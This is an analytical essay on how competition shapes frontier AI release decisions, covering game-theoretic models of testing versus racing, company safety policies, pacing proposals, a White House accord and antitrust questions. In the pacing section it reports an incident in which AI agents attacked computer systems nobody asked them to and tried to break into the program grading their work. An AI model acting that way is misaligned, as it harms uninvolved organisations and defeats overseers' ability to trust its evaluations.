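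On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause puts more sales at risk because customers may choose a rival's newer model in the meantime. Any trust Anthropic gains will have to bring in enough business to make up for those lost sales.

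## What delay costs and how rivals change the decision

A company that launches after a rival misses sales while it waits and can lose more afterwards, because some customers will stay with the rival. The size of this later loss depends heavily on how long they stay.

Suppose a late launch cuts the invented company's share from 50 to 30 percent of a market that yields $100 million in profit every three months. The company earns $20 million less in the first three months after launch. If it then wins back half of the remaining lost share every three months, the total loss is about $40 million. If it never wins any back, the present value of the loss is about $830 million at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. A company that mistakes a temporary disadvantage for a permanent one would overstate this part of the cost of delay about twentyfold.

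### How long a lead lasts in AI

User data may give a company a lasting lead. In a report that Choi and colleagues cite, the Portuguese competition authority emphasises unusual requests, which are hard for developers to anticipate and which a company with more users sees more often. But Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that data gives less of an advantage if rivals can obtain similar data or if additional data soon stops helping.

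How easily a customer can switch suppliers depends on how it uses a model. A company that only sends text to a model and reads the reply can often switch in days. Customers that would have to redo more work can still switch when they have a reason to, as Palantir did over Anthropic's 30-day data rule.

A lead could also grow if better models speed up the research behind the next ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data on the industry, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This figure doesn't show how much faster their research goes. Rivals can buy access to any model the leader sells, so only unreleased models give the leader an exclusive benefit. A company that tests a model for three more months before release could still use it internally during that time, although internal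 use carries risks too.

Followers in AI are close behind the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity abilities that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Yet the six leading Chinese AI companies, including Z.ai, earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A small lead in ability can evidently accompany a large lead in sales. Some of the sales gap may come from lower prices in China, free downloads and American customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers, so it does not measure first-mover advantage alone.

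Anthropic's history is evidence that launching first does not give a company a lasting advantage. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. Yet Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2025. But nobody can tell how much more Anthropic would have earned without the delay, and companies that launched late and failed get less attention.

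Research on older products avoids some of that bias. In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had disappeared. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the companies that became early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. That gap is far longer than any delay for testing, and few of those products improved by learning from their users, as AI systems can. None of this evidence gives a reliable figure for the share an early AI release would keep, so a company should check how its decision changes across a range of shares.

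### Two companies with the same choice

Choi and colleagues add a second company, identical to the first, to their release model. When the two split the market evenly, a company with a safe model earns half the profit, and one with a faulty model pays half the liability because half as many people use it. An early entrant with a safe model keeps a share *k* of the market when the other company arrives.

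Suppose the rival has the same 10 percent chance of a fault, 80 percent detection rate and $1.2 billion liability as the invented company, and that their faults are unrelated. There are four possible cases.

| Which models are safe | Chance | Company's profit if both release now | Company's average profit if both test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Only the company's | 9% | $150 million | $90 million |
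| Only the rival's | 9% | −$600 million | −$120 million |
| Neither | 1% | −$600 million | −$216 million |
| **Expected profit** | | **$34.5 million** | **$35.6 million** |

The $90 million is an average. If the rival's test catches its fault, the company is the only seller in the second period and earns $100 million. If the test misses, the company earns $50 million. In the bottom two cases, the company loses money only when its own test misses the fault, which happens 20 percent of the time. It then pays $600 million if the rival is also selling and $1.2 billion if the rival is not.

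Testing is still more profitable for the pair, but only by $1.1 million each, compared with $6 million for a company with no rival. Testing exposes a faulty model only 80 percent of the time, while an early release always does, which leaves a safe competitor with the whole market in the second period.

The companies may also choose differently. In millions of dollars, the company's expected profit is

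**release while the rival tests = 81(1 + k) + 9(1.8 + 0.2k) − 120 = 82.8k − 22.8**

**test while the rival releases = 81(1 − k) − 21.6(1 − k) + 9 − 2.4 = 59.4(1 − k) + 6.6**

In the first formula, the company pays the full $1.2 billion if its model is faulty, because it serves the market alone. In the second, it gets a share of 1 − *k* of the market if the rival's model is safe, and the whole market if the rival's model has failed. With *k* at 70 percent, the company's profits are as follows.

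| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests first** | $35.6 million | $24.4 million |
| **Company releases now** | $35.2 million | $34.5 million |

The company should make the same choice it expects from its rival, whether that is to test or to release. Both testing and both releasing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse outcome, in which both release, to fear of missing out.

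Testing gains the company only $0.5 million if the rival also tests, but loses it $10.1 million if the rival releases. The company should therefore release if it thinks the rival is more than about 5 percent likely to do so. If an early entrant kept only 60 percent of the market, that threshold would rise to 68 percent.

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by testing if the share is below about 53 percent and by releasing early if it is above about 71 percent. Above 71 percent, the company would release early even if it could trust a promise from the rival to test. The result is a race to the bottom in which both companies release early and earn slightly less than if both had tested.

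These figures exclude the cost of the test. At the earlier price of $2.6 million, two companies that both test would each expect $33.0 million, less than the $34.5 million from releasing now, so they would skip the tests even if they decided together. Society would still gain about $52 million from the tests, before subtracting their cost, if an accident does $3 billion of harm and consumers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit.

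The assumption that liability halves with market share also has a large effect. It is reasonable for claims from individual users, but a single attack made with the help of a faulty model could cost its developer $1.2 billion regardless of how many customers it had. If both companies always faced the full liability, each would lose $25.5 million by releasing together. With *k* at 70 percent, the stable outcome would then be for one company to release and the other to test.

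Larger liability also reduces the pressure to release early. At $1.5 billion, the amount that would give a company without rivals the right incentive on when to release, both companies testing is a stable outcome for any value of *k*. Fear of missing out could still lead them to release early, but only if an early entrant kept more than 75 percent of the market.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

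Competing models may share faults because their developers use similar methods and training data. If they do, a company can learn about faults in its own model by watching a rival's release, which gives it a reason to wait for the results before releasing that model.

In the extreme case, the two models are either both faulty or both safe. If an early entrant keeps 60 percent of the market, the stable outcome with the invented company's numbers is for one company to release and the other to wait. The company that releases expects $24 million, while the one that waits expects $36 million because it sells only if its rival's release has shown that both models are safe.

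If an early entrant keeps only 55 percent, neither company wants to go first. Both test, and each expects $23.4 million, although each would expect $30 million if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the companies' combined profit. If an accident would cause $3 billion of harm, society gains $12 million when both companies hold back.

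Similarity between models can also intensify a race. If a company's model is safe, a similar rival model is more likely to be safe too. The company is then more likely to face competition later and has more to gain from an early lead. Choi and colleagues find that this effect dominates when tests are accurate, because a company with a good test learns little from its rival's release.

They also find that, as the chance of a fault rises, the problem usually changes from racing to waiting too long, and then disappears because neither company would release early even if they decided together. They derive these general results for models with more than a 50 percent chance of a fault and a liability equal to one period's profit. Few companies would consider selling such a product, so the order of the three outcomes is more useful than the exact boundaries between them.

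### When a disaster would hit every company

Liability deters the invented company from releasing a faulty model because the company can avoid liability by not releasing it. But a disaster large enough to ruin the whole industry would hit the company even if a rival caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race with this shared risk to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.

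Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to whoever comes second, I the cost of releasing, λ the chance of disaster and H the loss to each competitor if it happens. The expected payoffs are

**go first = (1 − λ)(1 − S)V − λH − I**

**come second = (1 − λ)SV − λH**

The expected loss from a disaster, λH, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them. Going first is better if V is larger than I ÷ [(1 − λ)(1 − 2S)], no matter how bad the disaster would be. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if V is larger than (I + λH) ÷ [(1 − λ)(1 − S)].

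For example, suppose releasing costs $1 billion, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, a disaster would cost each competitor $100 billion, and coming second earns 10 percent of the prize. A competitor would rather go first than second for any prize above $1.4 billion, but it should expect to lose money on any prize below $13.6 billion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost each competitor $200 billion instead, the upper limit rises to $25.9 billion and the lower limit stays the same.

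A company that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of disaster at 8 percent and its rival's at 10 percent, releasing first lowers its expected loss by $2 billion. That exceeds the $1 billion cost of release, so it would release first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both companies can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about which is safer.

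Tan's result depends on a choice between going first and following a rival that is about to release. If the rival would also wait, waiting reduces the danger because both have more time for safety research. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the decision before a race starts and find that a severe enough disaster can make mutual restraint stable. A company should therefore ask whether its rival will release regardless before treating the size of a shared disaster as irrelevant.

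The formulas also suggest two ways to weaken the race. One is liability that falls only on whoever releases, because it does not cancel out of the formulas. The other is sharing the prize, because the threshold for going first rises without limit as the second competitor's share approaches half.

### More rivals and better information

The number of competitors matters partly because each new one makes it less likely that any one company will win by being careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model of *n* teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at one, a disaster at zero, and a rival's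 success at 1 − e, where *e* measures the teams' enmity.

If a team does not know anyone's skill, including its own, it can raise its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ by cutting safety by a small amount ε. Each extra chance of winning is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's, multiplied by the chance that the AI works. But the team also has a 1 ÷ n chance of winning anyway, and then its AI is more dangerous by ε. The two effects balance at

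**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

with a maximum of one. If μ is one and the teams regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams think a rival's success half as good as their own, they choose complete safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make a race more dangerous, but through how each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of them towards speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may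 as well try to win.

That critical number also determines whether giving companies more resources makes them safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more computing power always brings AGI sooner. If there are few enough competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work while developing faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with only a few companies.

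The models differ on whether rivals should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. The chance is also 67 percent if every team's skill is public, because the leading team cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind.

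Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing at full speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits.

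The companies can either race or slow to the pace of safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 8 percent a year if they race and 4 percent if they pace. Two equally advanced companies then do better by pacing if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 4 percent a year. But that alone is not enough to make them pace, because each could still gain by moving ahead of the other.

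Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. In between, both are stable, as they are for the invented company when an early entrant keeps 70 percent of the market. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies' top speed.

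Pacing works because a company that sees its rival pull ahead can race to catch up, which limits what the rival gains. A company that hides its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other later, so information about a rival's progress cannot limit the rival's gains in this way. AI companies release several models a year and can react to one another, which makes the argument for openness about unreleased models stronger than the 2013 analysis suggests.

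### How much of the hurry comes from competition

A company with no rivals would still have some reason to hurry, because profit today is worth more than profit later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition adds to that urgency. In the paper's model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, as it advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous AI models arrive.

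Gan calculates that an industry deciding together would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate. Three separate companies would each require a 0.75 percent reduction, because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Competition for commercial leadership raises the required reduction to 8.3 percent, 33 times what the industry would require if it decided together.

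| Who decides | Months to the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies under one rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies with no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under one rule, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

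Removing the prize for speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if each company first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the prize would then account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The share depends on which change comes first because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, removing the prize accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

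A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, because in their model rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up when one company slows down slightly, if the prize for leading is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

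Gan's percentages are only as reliable as the scenario behind them. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes companies spend half their computing power on research. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize for speed explains 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65 percent. Below about 12 percent, no strength of competition can make companies spend that much on research. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they do not cover a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

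### Evidence from real races

Scientists also race each other, and the quality of some of their work is easier to measure than the quality of an AI company's testing. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could compare thousands of projects.

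Hill and Stein expected the most promising projects to attract the most competitors, and therefore the most haste. They found that structures with more scientific potential did draw more competition, and that researchers finished them faster and at lower quality. These patterns were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused part of the difference, though promising structures may also be harder to work out. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

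In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race to determine a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, though 20 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal. A moderate reward for being first was apparently enough to make people rush. This suggests that AI companies might cut corners even in a market that isn't winner-take-all, although a poor protein structure harms far fewer people than a dangerous AI system, and other scientists can redo the work.

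In a laboratory experiment, participants competed over repeated rounds of investment in research and invested most when they were close to their rivals (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010, *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*). If AI companies behave similarly, the pressure to skip a test is greatest when competitors are only a few months apart.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested a choice like the invented company's, in which everyone prefers the same outcome but loses by attempting it alone. Each participant chose a number from one to seven. Everyone earned the most if the whole group chose seven, but anyone who chose a high number lost money if somebody else chose a low one. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to one within four rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached seven. Participants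 risked only small sums and could not cause an accident, but the results suggest that two AI companies could learn to wait for each other's tests more easily than a dozen could.

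## How companies' safety commitments have held up under competition

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough as the company tried to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing.

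Insiders blamed competition, but OpenAI did not accept that explanation. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company under pressure to launch has more reason to automate its tests.

A shorter test can also be more profitable, even without competition. Suppose the invented company had no rival and could replace its three-month test with a one-week test that delays the launch by only a week. It would lose about $7 million of expected sales instead of $90 million. The long test catches 80 percent of faults, but the short one would be more profitable if it caught just 11 percent. Using the earlier figures for public harm and consumer benefit, the short test would have to catch about 25 percent to be the better choice for society. If it caught 15 or 20 percent,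 the company would choose it even without a rival, and the public would be worse off.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The new version added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

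This clause explicitly allows a company to weaken its standard because of competition. The rationale is that a safeguard prevents less harm if people who want to misuse a model can use a competitor's instead. That may be true of harm to others, but the availability of other models does little to reduce the company's own liability, because a victim can still sue the company whose model the attacker used. The clause could also lower standards step by step if each company treats the others' weaker standards as a change in the risks, and so a reason to weaken its own.

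Anthropic made an exception for competition in its safety policy before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the safeguards a model needs to the danger it poses. Over three main versions, Anthropic expanded the exception until it became part of the rule.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What it would do about reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|
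| 1 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind the models' abilities | Loosen the limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2 (October 2024) | Neither train nor release a model that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Possibly lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
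| 3 (February 2026) | Delay development if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Aim to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, without a promise to stop alone |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the third version of its policy. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to regulate. The old policy would also eventually have required some security that one company could not achieve alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

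Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition as a reason for the change. He told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the company had given in to market incentives. The new version's release two days before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms was probably a coincidence, because that dispute concerned military uses of Claude.

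Under the new condition, the promise applies only when it is easiest to keep. A company with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers, while each company in a close race can doubt that it is ahead. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for its safety work, which it can do regardless of its rivals. The reports make the company's actions easier to see, but they do not require it to stop.

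### When companies accepted a cost

Companies have also voluntarily given up sales. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic still earned some revenue from the preview. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it cost $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of the best public models in November. Because Anthropic restricted the release despite competition, the decision is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But Anthropic was also short of chips in 2026, and selling an expensive model to everyone might have displaced other business.

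OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a similar case. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI delayed the model because of its behaviour, and competition made the delay more expensive. Later that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would postpone its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This postponement may have been a small sacrifice, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

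On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Competition is a plausible cause, but managers can dismiss warnings for other reasons, including a record of false alarms. The report and the delay of Astra together make it hard to reach a single judgement of the company. After an incident, managers are more likely to believe the next warning, and another accident would look worse in court, so OpenAI would probably become more careful even if competition stayed the same.

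The stock market may add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that spending, the leading developers will have to keep customers from moving to cheaper models with downloadable weights. A long pause would therefore be expensive, but this does not show that investors caused any particular decision.

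### The proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

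Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want them to stop training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about those risks because models were too weak.

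His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

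Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators cost money and may expose embarrassing faults, but their presence alone does not delay a release. The second step would delay releases, so Amodei wants rivals to act together. Competition is his stated reason for not promising the whole plan alone. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

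Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way. In his account, the company tells investors that it will accept embedded evaluators but that the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. He also reads its main business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and writes that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Amodei wants to restrict that same process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would race without a common rule but prefer to slow down under one, like a company that tests only when it expects its rival to test. A successful campaign for pacing would still restrict the business plan that investors are funding.

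In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general limit on the pace of progress. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards the other principles. He also writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't measure those sacrifices, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

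In November, Anthropic went further than the policy Mowshowitz describes by delaying training and pausing releases of new advanced models without waiting for a rival to act or a law to pass. However, a temporary pause is a much smaller commitment than a permanent limit on the speed of development, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. According to Parekh, they disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training them. Some feared that executives would put profit first, but this was a prediction about the effects of competition, and the models were still unreleased.

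OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withholds a model also loses sales but can still use the model to speed up its research, so competition continues while customers wait longer.

### How a common rule changes the calculation

A rule that applies to every company removes much of the disadvantage of being careful first. Suppose the invented company and its identical rival both face a fine for releasing a model without the three-month test. If an early entrant keeps 70 percent of the market and the rival releases, the company earns $10.1 million more by releasing than by testing, and it also saves the test's $2.6 million cost. A fine of more than $12.7 million that was sure to be imposed would therefore make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. If early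 entrants kept the whole market, the fine would have to exceed $30.5 million. If regulators caught only half of the violations, the fines would have to be twice as large.

A voluntary agreement might not be enough even if both companies could trust it. After paying for the tests, each company earns $1.5 million less if both test than if both release without testing, so neither has a financial reason to sign. A law requiring both to test would leave society about $47 million better off. Companies are likely to agree on rules that raise their combined profit, but preventing harm to others may require a rule that lowers it.

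Existing laws mostly set minimum standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change the hypothetical company's decision. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but providers do not need approval before release. The Act's maximum fine of at least €15 million could be enough to change the company's decision at a 70 percent share, but only if the company thought a fine was very likely.

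Pre-release approval is stricter because a company can't release a model first and pay a fine later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. For the invented company with no rival, each month of waiting would cost about $30 million in expected profit. The government could avoid much of that cost by reviewing the model while the company was still testing it.

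The US government has so far chosen voluntary review. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, and that industry raised objections before the period shrank to 30. Competition was the stated reason for the postponement and a plausible reason for the shorter review, though the worry was as much about other countries as about rival companies.

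In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the details of that review, which were still confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy weakens a voluntary scheme because a company that submits its model cannot easily tell whether its rivals face the same review, so it has less reason to believe that they are waiting too.

### The White House accord

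In late September 2026, Trump and the leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

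The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it neither limits how fast companies develop nor sets penalties. Mascellino's account of the text supports that reading. In Gan's model, audits can help only by increasing or improving safety work. If audits made each of three companies spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research into new abilities, the chance would fall to 4 percent.

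The first of those figures depends on an odd response, in which companies that spend 25 percent on safety put the other 75 percent into making models more capable and leave nothing for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals, though a real company would need it to pay for its chips. Gan's model may therefore understate what audits can achieve. It also omits the possibility that an auditor finds a serious fault and the board delays a release until engineers have fixed it. The signatories agreed to ensure that identified problems are remedied, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require them to stop a release in the meantime.

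Outside audits also need auditors people trust. Mills describes concern that some evaluators have close ties to AI companies and share investors and funders with them. An auditor who depends on the industry for future work has a reason to avoid a finding that would delay a launch.

### Agreements between companies and antitrust law

If laws are slow and a company loses customers by pausing alone, companies could agree to pause together. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint testing standard can be lawful if its benefits to competition outweigh its harms. An agreement to delay better products is harder to defend because it resembles an agreement to limit output. In 1978, an engineering society argued that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would make buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court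 rejected that argument.

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and other AI leaders soon joined his call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

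The consumers who brought the lawsuit will need evidence of an agreement, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour as enough by itself. Several executives can each call for a slowdown without having agreed to one. But the lawsuit makes it riskier for a company to announce the conditions under which it would slow down, even though rivals learn from such announcements that waiting would be safe.

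According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

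Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes protect such work to different degrees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether current law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation or whether agencies should issue clearer guidance. Gan suggests separating safety and research-pacing standards from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that this does not prove an exemption harmless. The separation is easiest for a shared test and hardest for an agreed release date, which protects the public from a faulty model but also limits competition between the companies.

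### Who gains from common rules

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) raises the suspicion behind the "moat-digging" charge, noting that large American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their commercial edge. The objection has some force because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, that would equal 0.2 percent of OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending in 2024 but 7 percent of MiniMax's most recent annual figure. Anthropic has also lobbied for more than voluntary standards, calling in June 2026 for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

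The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small developers, and both California and the EU reserve their strictest duties for the largest models or companies. A limit on the most advanced models would also restrict the leaders first. If the best downloadable models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, a one-year pause that applied only to the leaders could erase their advantage there, so a company that wanted only to protect its position would be unwise to ask for that rule.

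A company might well ask for a rule that slows everyone equally. Gan notes that equal compliance keeps companies in the same order, and Amodei seems to make a similar point when he promises pacing without lost commercial advantage. Such a rule could still reduce the danger, since a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public. Lawmakers have reason to check who would bear the costs of each proposal, and to let people other than the leading companies set the thresholds.

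Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a faulty model would work for companies that run models on their own servers, but it would effectively ban publishing weights. Requiring tests before publication is easier to justify, because testing matters much more when the developer cannot undo the release.

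## What medical AI and driverless cars show about paying for validation

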